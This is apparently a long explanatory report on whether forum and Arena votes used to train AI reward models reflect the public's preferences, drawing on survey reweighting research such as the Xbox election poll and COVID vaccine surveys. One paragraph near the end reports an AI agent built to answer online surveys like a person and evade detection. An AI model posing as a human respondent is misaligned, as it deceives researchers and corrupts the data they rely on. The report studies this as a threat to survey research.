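Frick and colleagues found that always choosing the longer answer agreed with 59.8 percent of the Arena votes, while the best AI judges they tested reached 68.6 percent. Training on Stack Exchange therefore beat this much simpler method by only 3 points, training on Quora roughly matched it, and training on Reddit did worse.

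The Qwen team attributes Stack Exchange's lead to higher-quality data. Its voters may want something closer to what Arena's visitors want, but its answers may also look more like a chatbot's, or its votes may be less noisy. *WorldPM* describes drawing two responses at random from each post and doesn't mention a timestamp rule, so some Reddit comments may have received more votes simply because they were posted earlier. The sites differ in their voters, texts and design, so comparing them can't show which of these matters.

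### What improves with more votes

The team then trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and tracked their loss on 12 test sets.

As they were trained on more votes, models of all three sizes got steadily better at spotting flawed answers, such as ones that contained an inserted factual error or drifted off topic. On tests of coding, mathematics and factual knowledge, the largest model improved throughout, but the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones and the smallest didn't improve on any.

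Training on more votes did not help the models predict subjective preferences. The team tested the models against Arena votes, labels from annotators who followed written guidelines, and judgments by GPT-4. In each test the loss soon stopped falling, and in some it rose.

More votes helped most on questions that a narrow but expert crowd can judge well enough. Another 10 million votes made no difference on tone or how much detail to include, where people can reasonably differ.

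One possible explanation is that Stack Exchange voters want different things from the people whose preferences the subjective tests measure. Training on more Stack Exchange votes would then bring the model closer to those voters' preferences but not to anyone else's. The Qwen team suspects a conflict of this kind, particularly over style, but also blames noisy annotations. In two of the team's examples, Arena visitors preferred a wrong proof and broken code, while the model preferred the correct versions.

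Disagreement among voters also limits how accurately any model can predict their votes. If 70 percent of voters prefer one answer and 30 percent the other, no model can agree with more than 70 percent of the votes on that pair. This can't fully explain why the vote-trained models plateaued on the Arena votes, because the AI judges that Frick and colleagues tested did better. But a plateau doesn't show that the voters were unrepresentative.

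### Length and style

The clearest pattern the models learned was a preference for longer answers. Early in training, a *WorldPM* model was right on 82 percent of held-out Stack Exchange pairs when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57 percent when it was shorter. With more training, accuracy rose slowly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and stayed about the same on the others.

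The model's choices followed length more closely than the voters' choices did. A model that has to pick a winner is likely to exaggerate voters' tendencies somewhat. If longer answers win 55 percent of the pairs that the model can't otherwise tell apart, it will be most accurate on those pairs if it chooses the longer answer every time.

Training on more votes reduced the models' exaggeration of voters' preference for longer answers. When the models were used to pick the best of 256 candidate responses to each prompt, those trained on more votes picked shorter responses on average. But even a model that reproduces voters' taste perfectly is biased if voters like longer answers more than the public does.

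Fein and colleagues measured how their filtering rules affected what a small model learned from r/WritingPrompts. The model's accuracy on the LitBench test set levelled off at about 70 percent when it was trained on 1.03 million pairs without length balancing, and at 65 percent when it was trained on 395,000 pairs without the timestamp rule. They take this as support for the full set of rules, but they built the test set with the same rules, so it favours models trained on similarly filtered pairs.

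A preference for long answers isn't by itself evidence of selection bias. The Qwen team suggests that longer replies often reflect more effort, which people who never vote may also appreciate. Still, the influence of style seems to vary with the judges. Adjusting for length and formatting considerably changed the results on Arena votes and GPT-4 judgments but hardly affected those on the guideline-based annotations. The annotators may have had different tastes from Arena's visitors, or they may have been following guidelines to disregard style.

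### Vote margins and discarded pairs

The Qwen team grouped training pairs by the difference in votes and found that its size had little effect on accuracy. Larger differences should make better training data if unequal turnout reverses many close labels. On the Arena benchmark, training on pairs that differed by one or two votes gave 63.1 percent accuracy, and training on pairs that differed by 11 or more gave 62.5 percent. Pairs with larger differences gave better results on RewardBench (85.2 percent to 79.9), but those with smaller differences did better on another benchmark (75.2 percent to 71.1).

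This is weak evidence about turnout because the ratio of the votes, not the difference, protects a label from turnout effects. A win by 111 votes to 100 is in the group with the largest differences, but its ratio is only 1.11, compared with 2 for a 2-to-1 win in the group with the smallest differences.

In an SHP experiment, a model was trained on askculinary pairs in which the preferred comment had at least twice the other's score, with at most five pairs per post. It was more accurate on test pairs with score ratios below 3.5 than a model trained on more data without these limits. Larger ratios therefore seem to give cleaner labels, although the cap on pairs per post may also have helped. The test labels still came from askculinary's voters, so the result doesn't show that the cleaner labels were more representative.

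*WorldPM* also tests pairs that developers might discard as noise, in which an existing reward model's scores for the two answers disagreed with the voters. A new model trained on the strongest disagreements matched 37.3 percent of the Arena votes and 15.8 percent of the RewardBench labels, far below chance. The paper concludes that the disputed votes contain preferences as learnable as the rest, but in the opposite direction, and that developers should treat them as genuine.

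Random labels would produce the same pattern. With 1,000 randomly labeled pairs, the existing reward model's ranking would differ from the label on about 500. A new model trained on only those 500 would learn to reverse the existing model's rankings, because every label contradicts them. The disputed votes may well reflect real preferences, but the experiment can't distinguish them from noise.

### Is there one world preference?

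The Qwen team's *WorldPM* (World Preference Modeling) aims for a unified representation of human preferences and calls those preferences "domain-agnostic". To test this, the team trained separate models on Stack Overflow, the Mathematics site, and Stack Exchange's other sites combined. The models scored 63.3, 62.9 and 62.7 percent respectively on the Arena votes, and their scores were also close on most of the other benchmarks.

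These scores don't contradict the warning in SHP's documentation that a model trained on one subreddit, such as askculinary, will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as askcarguys. The Qwen team tested its models on general benchmarks of chatbot answers, where it helps to recognise a relevant, complete and accurate response. A model can learn to do that from any serious question-and-answer site. Predicting which car-repair comment will score higher also takes some knowledge of cars and of what that subreddit's readers expect, which a model trained on cooking answers may not have learned.

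Equal scores also don't show that the models learned the same preferences. Two models that are each right on 63 percent of pairs could disagree with each other on as many as 74 percent, if they were never wrong on the same pair. To test whether mathematicians and programmers agree, the team would need to compare the models' choices pair by pair, or use each model to predict the other site's votes. It ran cross-predictions between Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora and found Stack Exchange transferred best, but it based the "domain-agnostic" claim on the benchmark scores. Stack Exchange's sites also share one set of voting rules and probably many of the same users.

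Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, looked for differences between communities. Their dataset, ComPRed, has more than a million comment pairs from 187 subreddits on science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. They chose groups of subreddits that discuss similar topics but have different values or norms. For example, r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while r/History doesn't.

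They first trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name and measured how often each predicted the higher-scoring comment:

| Topic | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---:|---:|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

Including the subreddit's name adds between 0.1 and 1.2 points. A model can often guess the community from the question, so this small gain is weak evidence that the communities want much the same thing. For example, a post asking how conservatives should respond to a bill reveals its readers' politics. In a later experiment with language models, Kumar and colleagues found that adding the name was less likely to improve an answer when the subreddit was easier to predict from the question.

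In one experiment, researchers trained one language model with subreddit names and another without. GPT-4 then judged which model's answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit, and chose the model trained with names in 55 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the topic. When the researchers gave that model a random subreddit's name, its answers won only 41 to 48 percent of the time against those written with the correct name. The drop was largest for politics.

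GPT-4 had the subreddit's name when it judged the answers, so it may have rewarded those that fit a stereotype of the community. The researchers also asked people to predict which answer the community would upvote, rather than give their own preference. They picked the model given the subreddit's name 46.5 percent of the time and the model without it 37.1 percent, with the rest ties. In r/Conservative the gap was much wider, at 50.6 to 27.6. Some of these people were new to the subreddit and had spent only 5 to 10 minutes browsing it.

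The two studies are compatible, because communities can share a dislike of irrelevant or mistaken answers and still differ over politics or how much evidence an answer needs. The Qwen team's benchmarks mostly measure preferences that communities share, while Kumar and colleagues picked topics on which communities were likely to differ. Zhou and Li (2026) found in *RMGAP* that differences in preference matter for reward models in general. They argue that existing benchmarks assume a universal preference, and built one in which different prompts call for different preferences. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response only 49.3 percent of the time.

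ComPRed suggests that who votes can matter, since communities seem to disagree on some topics. It doesn't show that a subreddit's voters differ from its readers who don't vote. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that by using vote totals they treat each community as if all its members had the same preferences.

### Chatbot Arena's voters chose themselves too

A good score on the Arena benchmark would be reassuring if Arena's voters represented the public. Voters had to hear about Chatbot Arena, want to compare language models without being paid, and stay long enough to vote. Frick and colleagues call their data an "unbiased estimate" of human preference because it combines many diverse people, but a large and varied crowd can still be self-selected. The public vote log doesn't record voters' ages or occupations. It identifies each voter only by a code derived from a network address, according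 to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*.

The French government runs a similar site but is more cautious about its voters. *compar:IA* (2026) describes them as self-selected and more interested in AI than most people, and warns that their preferences may not match those of other chatbot users, especially people with weaker digital skills. Visitors may also write short prompts to test the models rather than to solve real problems. People with urgent work, such as a hospital analyst who needs a script fixed before lunch, are unlikely to compare two anonymous models first.

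Two self-selected groups of voters can agree with each other and both differ from the public. Suppose that, given two correct answers, 70 percent of the public prefers the one with more explanation, but 60 percent of technology enthusiasts prefer the shorter one. If enthusiasts cast nearly all the votes on both Stack Exchange and Chatbot Arena, a model trained on Stack Exchange votes would learn to choose the shorter answer. It would agree with 60 percent of the Arena votes, which is close to the best forum's score in *WorldPM*, but with only 30 percent of the public.

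Arena votes avoid several problems with forum votes. Visitors see both answers side by side, don't know which model wrote which, and can't see earlier votes. This removes herding, but the votes still come only from people who choose to visit.

Some evidence suggests that the mix of visitors affects the results. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the site's votes by prompt language. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on average but noticeably less well with some language groups. English prompts make up 55 percent of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, so a different mix of languages could change which answers appear to have majority support. People who write in different languages may also ask different questions, so taste may not explain all of the difference between groups.

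Other evidence suggests that comparisons are fairly stable over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet in 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. A label that records only which answer is better may therefore be little affected when voters' standards change. But the study had no votes from people who never visit Chatbot Arena, so it doesn't show whether they would agree with those who voted.

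### What would count as evidence

To find selection bias, researchers need to change who judges while keeping the answers and their presentation the same, which none of these training experiments does. A low benchmark score could result from different texts, noisy labels or a weak model, and a high score could result from two crowds sharing the same bias.

Fein and colleagues tested a reward model trained on Reddit votes with people outside Reddit. Language models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model selected the best and worst story for each prompt. The researchers showed these pairs to 46 paid workers in the United States and Britain, who chose the story the model rated best 57 percent of the time and the one it rated worst 41 percent of the time.

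Some of what Reddit's voters enjoy therefore appeals to other readers. But 57 percent is a modest majority for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories, and well below the 78 percent accuracy the reward model achieved on held-out Reddit pairs. The drop doesn't measure selection bias, because the workers read AI-written stories that nobody on Reddit had voted on. The 78 percent also measures agreement with vote totals, whereas the 57 percent measures agreement with individual choices, which are usually harder to predict. The researchers say LitBench reflects the preferences of Reddit's users, whom they describe as disproportionately male and educated.

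A more decisive experiment would show the same forum answers, without scores or authors' names, to regular voters and to readers who never vote. If 65 percent of the voters and 45 percent of the non-voters chose the longer answer, and the gap was too large to be chance, that would be direct evidence that their preferences differ. If the two groups agreed with each other but not with the original votes, the mismatch would more likely come from herding, position or the other influences that a blind test removes.

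## Opt-in surveys checked against known answers

A developer can't check vote-based labels against the preferences of people who never voted, because nobody recorded those preferences. Pollsters can sometimes compare a self-selected sample with a later election result or official count, which shows how far off the sample was and whether reweighting it helped. Reweighting has worked very well in some of these tests and poorly in others, depending mostly on what the researchers knew about the people who answered.

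### Four ways to reweight a sample

Forums don't publish who cast each vote, but suppose one did. Of 200 voters, 140 prefer a terse answer and 60 prefer one with a long explanation, so support for the terse answer is 70 percent. The developer also knows what share of the target population belongs to each of four groups:

| Group | Share of target population | Voters | Voters who prefer the terse answer | Weight per voter |
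|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Professional programmers under 35 | 15% | 100 | 80 | 0.30 |
| Professional programmers 35 and over | 15% | 60 | 42 | 0.50 |
| Occasional programmers under 35 | 25% | 30 | 15 | 1.67 |
| Occasional programmers 35 and over | 45% | 10 | 3 | 9.00 |

*Post-stratification* takes the average within each group and weights it by the group's share of the population. Support is 80, 70, 50 and 30 percent in the four groups, so the estimate is 0.15 × 80 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.45 × 30, or 48.5 percent, and the majority changes sides. The weights in the last column, which are each group's population share divided by its share of the voters, give the same result. But the ten people in the fourth group now determine 45 percent of the estimate. If one more of them had preferred the terse answer, the estimate would have been 53 percent.

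*Raking* needs only the total for each characteristic, not the size of every combination. The developer might know that 30 percent of the population are professionals and that 40 percent are under 35, but not how many are both. Weighting the voters to match the occupation totals lowers support from 70 to 54 percent. Then weighting them to match the age totals lowers it to 51 percent, but raises the share of professionals from 30 to 34 percent, so the developer keeps alternating between the two adjustments until both sets of totals match. The final estimate is 49 percent. It differs slightly from the post-stratified estimate because, after raking, older professionals make up 21 percent of the weighted sample but 15 percent of the population.

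*Propensity weighting* starts with a reference sample that represents the population. The developer combines, for example, 200 reference records with the records of the 200 voters, and a model uses each person's characteristics to estimate how likely their record is to come from each source. Among the 100 older occasional programmers in the combined file, 90 come from the reference sample and 10 from the voters, so each of those voters gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. With four groups, this gives the same weights as post-stratification. The method is more useful with dozens of characteristics, which would split people into too many groups for post-stratification.

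*Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP)* keeps the population shares but replaces the raw group averages with estimates from a model. The raw figure of three out of ten is unreliable because the group is so small, yet it strongly affects the overall estimate. The model uses all 200 voters to estimate how age and occupation relate to preference, and pulls the figures for small groups towards what those relationships predict. If it moved support among the ten from 30 to 35 percent and left the other groups unchanged, the overall estimate would be about 51 percent.

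All four methods assume that selection is ignorable within groups, meaning that whether someone in a group votes doesn't depend on which answer they prefer. Suppose half of older occasional programmers prefer the terse answer, but those who dislike it are more likely to vote. True support in the population is then 57.5 percent. The unweighted figure is 12.5 points too high, and the post-stratified figure is 9 points too low because it gives each of ten unrepresentative voters a weight of nine.

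Forum data don't meet the requirements of any of these methods, because each needs the voters' characteristics and a developer who downloads the thread sees only vote totals. Each method also needs figures for the target population. Post-stratification and MRP need the size of every group, raking needs a total for each characteristic, and propensity weighting normally needs a file of individual records. A developer might find some of these figures in a census or a survey like Pew's, but can't use them without matching information about the voters.

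### Xbox players and the 2012 election

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) argue in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* that a badly skewed sample can still produce an accurate election forecast after proper adjustment. They ran a poll on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Anyone on the platform could answer up to once a day, and 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews.

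Men were 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65 percent of the sample but 19 percent of the electorate. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

The first time they took part, respondents gave their sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. These answers can combine in 176,256 ways, giving about one cell for every two respondents, so raw averages would have been useless in most cells. Wang and colleagues therefore used MRP. One model estimated the probability that a person in each cell supported either main candidate, and another estimated the probability that such a supporter favoured Barack Obama. The researchers then weighted the cells using 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters.

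Their estimate for the day before the election was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the median error was 1.8 points. Even among women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox users, their estimate of Obama's support differed from the 2012 exit poll by one point (49.5 versus 48.5 percent).

This result covers a single election, and Wang and colleagues made the adjustment afterwards, though with population data that existed beforehand. It is still strong evidence that weighting can correct an opt-in sample. The weighting probably worked because party and past vote predict the next vote extremely well. A Democrat who voted for Obama in 2008 would probably do so again whether or not he owned an Xbox, so self-selection causes little distortion once the model accounts for party and past vote.

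It is hard to name an equivalent for forum answers. Age and occupation might help predict whether a reader wants a long explanation, but that reader's earlier choices between similar answers would predict it better. A platform could perhaps reconstruct these choices from a user's voting history, but a developer who has only vote totals can't.

In a follow-up, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party affiliation and found that little of the movement in the polls came from people changing their minds. Most of it came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded. Gelman, who worked on both studies, describes a feedback effect in which a candidate's supporters become more willing to answer polls when the candidate is doing well, so a small change in opinion looks like a large one. The same could happen in a thread if an answer's supporters are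 more likely to vote when it is ahead. Its score would then rise whether or not opinion had changed, and the total wouldn't show which had happened.

### A survey with 250,000 responses a week

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran the largest in partnership with Facebook, the US Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse, and the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos ran the smallest.

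| Survey | Responses | Main characteristics used in weighting | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state, internal Facebook data | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, partisanship | 4.2 points |

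By the end of May, the Delphi-Facebook survey estimated vaccine uptake at 70 percent when the official figure was 53 percent, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). Bradley and colleagues used Meng's identity to calculate that the survey's effective sample size in April was less than 10. Its confidence intervals were too narrow to see on their graph. The Axios-Ipsos intervals were much wider and contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

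Facebook weighted the survey responses in two stages, according to *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (Barkay, Cobb and colleagues, 2020). It first used propensity weighting to make the respondents resemble its active adult users, based on age, gender, some geographical variables and other attributes that had correlated with survey answers in the past. It then post-stratified by state, age and gender to make the sample resemble all American adults, including those who don't use Facebook. To stop a few people from dominating, it capped each weight at 10 times the average. The weight of 9 in the earlier example would fall just within that cap.

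The survey was also less prone to self-selection than forum votes, because Facebook invited a random selection of its users each day. People could decline, but those with strong feelings could not seek it out.

Facebook's weights did not directly adjust for education or race. After weighting, 21 percent of respondents had no more than a high school education, compared with 39 percent of adults, and less educated people were less likely to have had a vaccine. This explains part of the error, but the Census Bureau did adjust for education and race and was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that partisanship and living in a rural area may also have mattered. Neither large survey asked about party, so neither team could have weighted on it.

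To separate the effect of weighting from that of recruitment, the researchers reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender. It then overestimated uptake by 2 points, one point more than before, while Delphi-Facebook was overestimating it by 11. Most of the small survey's advantage must therefore have come from something other than its better weights. Ipsos recruited its panel by mail from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. The surveys also used different wording for the question, so recruitment may not account for the whole gap.

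Facebook calculated survey weights without seeing anyone's answers. The universities sent it random ID numbers for the people who had responded, and it returned a weight for each. A forum could similarly calculate weights from its own account records and publish weighted vote totals without identifying anyone. The Delphi-Facebook result suggests that such totals could still be badly wrong, but they would at least correct for the user characteristics in those records.

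### Whether a biased survey can still rank

The people who ran Delphi-Facebook object, in *Big data, big problems*, that they designed it to follow trends and compare places, not to estimate a national percentage. If the survey overestimates uptake by the same amount in every state, it still ranks the states correctly. They calculate that on March 27, 2021, close to the survey's worst date for ranking states, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do it as well. By the summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000.

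This is a good objection to using one effective sample size for every purpose. A preference label is also only an order, so the objection would help developers if the bias were the same for both answers, but they can't assume that. In the earlier example, B beat A because B's supporters were twice as likely to vote.

Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's ranking of the states correlated at only 0.31 with the official ranking in March, when most states had similar rates, but at 0.78 in May, when the rates had spread out. Votes should likewise identify the preferred answer more reliably when readers strongly favour it. This fits Glenski and colleagues' finding that their players agreed with Reddit nearly 90 percent of the time when two images had very different scores.

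*Big data, big problems* also shows why an error measured once may not apply later. Suppose that people in one half of the population are twice as likely to get vaccinated, and four times as likely to answer the survey, as people in the other half. When 10 percent of the first half have been vaccinated, the true figure for the whole population is 7.5 percent and the survey gives 9 percent. When 80 percent of the first half have been vaccinated, the true figure is 60 percent and the survey gives 72 percent. The error has grown from 1.5 points to 12, although response rates have not changed. A developer who managed to measure the bias in one set of threads would have the same trouble applying it to threads where opinion divides differently.

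### Which adjustments helped

The Xbox and vaccine studies each concern one question. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested weighting on more questions for Pew in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* They bought three opt-in samples of more than 10,000 people each and compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys, on subjects such as smoking, home ownership and voting. They tried raking, propensity weighting and matching, both separately and in four combinations. Matching keeps the respondents who most resemble the members of a representative sample and discards the rest.

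Before weighting, the samples missed the benchmarks by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Weighting on age, sex, race, education and region reduced this to about 7.6. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it to 6.0 at best, so the best procedure removed only about 30 percent of the bias.

No method beat simple raking by more than 0.3 points, while adding the four political variables reduced the average error by a further 1.4 points. These variables helped most on political engagement, where the average error fell from 22.3 points unweighted to 10.6, but they made the estimates for personal finances slightly worse. Mercer and colleagues didn't test MRP, so their results don't contradict the Xbox study, but they do suggest that knowing people's party and past vote contributed more to its success than the statistical technique did.

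Collecting more interviews did not reduce the bias either. When the researchers raked samples of 2,000 and 8,000 people on all the variables, the average margin of error was 1.8 points for the smaller samples and 0.5 for the larger ones, but the average bias was 6.3 points for both.

The largest errors before weighting included 32 points for voting in the 2014 midterm elections and 29 for volunteering in the past year. People who join survey panels seem more likely to take part in other activities too. Forum voters have also chosen to contribute, so their votes may be least representative on questions related to willingness to take part, such as how much discussion a good answer should contain. If so, a developer would need to weight on that willingness, which is harder to find in census data than age.

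More recent tests have not settled how accurate opt-in samples are. Enns, Barry and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey*, describe a survey of 19,820 people that used several kinds of random and opt-in sampling. They compared it with the 2022 midterm results, birth records and a large government survey, and argue that the best method depends on what the researcher wants to know. Of the earlier studies they review, one found random samples more accurate across 40 benchmarks, but another, of 355 polls from the 2020 election, found opt-in polls more accurate than purely random ones. Elections may be an easier test for opt-in polls, because pollsters have spent decades learning which characteristics predict a vote. Nobody has done comparable work on what predicts a preference between two forum answers.

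### Bogus and automated respondents

Weighting also assumes that respondents tell the truth, as *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out, but many people in paid opt-in surveys do not. In November 2024, Pew ran an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults that included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 10 percent said they had visited the International Space Station and 6 percent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew had invented. Eighteen percent answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

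Removing these people cut the share of respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions from 7 percent to 1 percent. Another method, which kept only people whose names and addresses matched a database of registered voters, raised that share to 12 percent. Honest respondents were more likely to refuse to give their names, so the check removed many of them, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched.

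False answers can also make weighting harmful. Bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, and Pew Research Center found in 2023 that errors for these groups were on average nearly twice as large as for the whole population. A pollster who gives Hispanic respondents more weight because the sample has too few of them also gives more weight to people who falsely claimed to be Hispanic. In the forum example, one professional posing as an older occasional programmer would count nine times.

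Researchers disagree about how many respondents are now machines. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents AI as a severe danger to the field. Westwood built an agent that answered like a person and evaded detection, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) respond that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a panel that checks devices and past behaviour. One of them works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is fair. Mercer judged about 1 percent of written answers in Pew's survey to be probably AI-generated, and warns that subtler ones may have escaped notice. That survey is two years old,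 so it is a poor guide to what agents do now.

Forum voters don't usually earn money for each vote, so they have less reason than paid respondents to click at random. Some have other reasons to cheat, such as promoting their own answers. A developer can't give trap questions to people who voted years ago, so they have to rely on whatever checks the platform made at the time. AI agents can't have cast many of the votes in SHP, because most or all of those votes are too old.

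### Looking for nonresponse bias

The surest way to find bias in a sample is to compare its results with a known answer to the same question for the same population, as Bradley and colleagues did with vaccination records. Forum data contain no such answer for preferences, so a developer would have to create a benchmark by asking a random sample of people.

A survey can also match a benchmark by luck. *Big data, big problems* gives an example in which half the population has had a vaccine and only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and say no. The survey gives the correct figure of 50 percent despite severe selection and measurement errors.

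Pollsters who draw their sample from a list can compare the people who responded with those who did not. Voter lists in some states record party registration, and Enns and colleagues cite a finding that in 2022, registered Democrats answered *New York Times* Senate polls at a rate 28 percent higher than registered Republicans did. This finding directly measures, at least for party, the propensity ratio that forum data leave unknown. A ratio of 1.28 would be enough to make an answer lose the vote even if up to 56 percent of people preferred it. To make the same comparison, a developer would need a record of everyone who read a thread without voting. A platform's logs of signed-in users contain part of that record, but vote totals contain none of it.

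Another approach is to compare early and late responders. It assumes what survey researchers call a continuum of resistance, meaning that people who respond only after several reminders resemble those who never respond. Suppose a pollster invites 1,000 people. Two hundred answer at once, and 70 percent of them prefer A. A reminder brings in 100 more, of whom 60 percent prefer A, and a second reminder brings in 50, who are evenly split. Overall, 64 percent of respondents prefer A, but the decline with each reminder suggests that this figure may be too high. If the other 650 people resemble the last 50, the figure for all 1,000 is 55 percent.

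A researcher who has no records of reminders can use another sign of reluctance. Lafférs and colleagues used respondents' ratings of the interview, and detected no link between reluctance and opinion on four of their eight questions. They found a clear link on religion, and their correction reduced the share of people who called religion extremely important from 28 to 21 percent.

Forum votes can't support this comparison even if the developer knows when each vote arrived. Nobody sends readers reminders, so a person who votes two years after a question appeared may have only just run into the same problem, rather than having been reluctant to vote. If late voters favour A less than early voters did, the difference could also come from herding, position or a change in the site's audience.

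Randomised encouragement avoids most of these problems. Lafférs and colleagues point to the political scientist Michael Bailey's work on "randomized response instruments", which vary by chance how likely people are to respond. Suppose a pollster randomly divides 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000 and tries much harder to persuade one group to take part. In the ordinary group, 100 people respond and 70 of them, or 70 percent, prefer A. In the encouraged group, 300 respond and 165, or 55 percent, prefer A. The groups were alike to begin with, so if encouragement doesn't change anyone's opinion, the difference shows that willingness to respond is related to opinion. Presumably about 100 of the 300 would have responded anyway, and about 70 of those prefer A. Of the 200 who needed persuading, the other 95 supporters of A make up about 48 percent.

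Estimating the views of the 700 people who ignored even the strong encouragement requires a further assumption. But the pollster can detect nonignorable selection without knowing the true answer or anyone's age, occupation or party, which none of the weighting methods can do.

Using this method on a forum requires control of the platform. Reddit or Stack Exchange could ask a random half of a thread's readers which answer they preferred, then compare that half's votes with the other half's. A developer who downloads the finished totals can't do this. When Stack Overflow let users with little reputation vote in 2025, it could have measured how the new voters changed the results by giving free votes to only a random half of them at first. The upvotes that Wachs and colleagues gave out at random may have accidentally created a similar experiment, by giving some users the last points they needed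 to vote. Stack Overflow could check how those users went on to vote, but outside researchers can't.

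## Corrections tried on preference and feedback data

Researchers have tried to correct preference data by reweighting the people who judged the responses or by modeling which users give feedback. Reweighting requires information about each rater, while modeling requires an assumption about the users who stay silent that can't be tested with the feedback alone.

### Weighting raters to match a census

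Chatbot Arena relies on self-selected visitors. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, built an alternative called HUMAINE, for which they paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 language models. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. The participant then chose the better model or called a tie, first on four qualities, such as reasoning and communication style, and then overall.

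The researchers recruited people to fill 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country. A 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of these groups, so a simple average for each group would mix up the three influences. To separate them, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model. For a rater comparing models A and B, they calculate A's advantage as

η = θ_A − θ_B + (u_A − u_B) / √3,

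where θ is a model's baseline score and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The advantage then gives the probability of each verdict:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν) and P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν).

A higher ν means people call ties more readily. Two equally good models tie 10 percent of the time if ν is 0.22 and 65 percent if it is 3.7. Participants called ties at about the lower rate for the overall verdict and about the higher rate for trust and safety.

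The model is hierarchical, meaning it also estimates from the data how much groups tend to disagree along each characteristic. If age groups mostly agree, it pulls every age adjustment towards zero, so a few odd comparisons can't give one group an extreme score. In the last step, post-stratification, the researchers weight each group's adjustments by its census share.

The last step can change which model leads, as a simplified example with age alone shows. Suppose A's baseline score is 0.05 higher than B's. This is A's lead when each age group counts equally, because the adjustments average zero across the groups. Suppose the adjustments favour A by 0.8 among people under 35, neither model among people aged 35 to 54, and B by 0.8 among people aged 55 and over. With ν at 0.22, A wins 67 percent of comparisons in the youngest group and 28 percent in the oldest. If the three groups make up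 25, 35 and 40 percent of the population, the weighted adjustment is −0.12, or −0.07 after dividing by √3, which puts B ahead by 0.02.

In the actual data, preferences varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models.

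Some of this movement must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have moved ranks about as much for ethnicity and politics as for age. The larger figure for age therefore probably reflects a real difference. That difference may come partly from topic as well as taste, since participants chose their own topics and older people may have asked about different things.

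### What the census weights leave out

The participants came from the opt-in panel of Prolific, which employs all three researchers. Weighting can give people over 55 the right share of the total, but those in the sample all signed up to do online studies for money. They may be more comfortable with chatbots than others their age, which the census figures don't measure.

Petrova and colleagues list gender, education and socioeconomic status as characteristics future work could add. They do weight on politics, which reduced the bias in Pew's tests of opt-in samples but left most of it in place. Unlike Pew, they had no benchmark for checking their results, and they don't compare their weighted ranking with an unweighted one. HUMAINE is good evidence that groups of raters disagree, but not of how close its ranking is to the public's.

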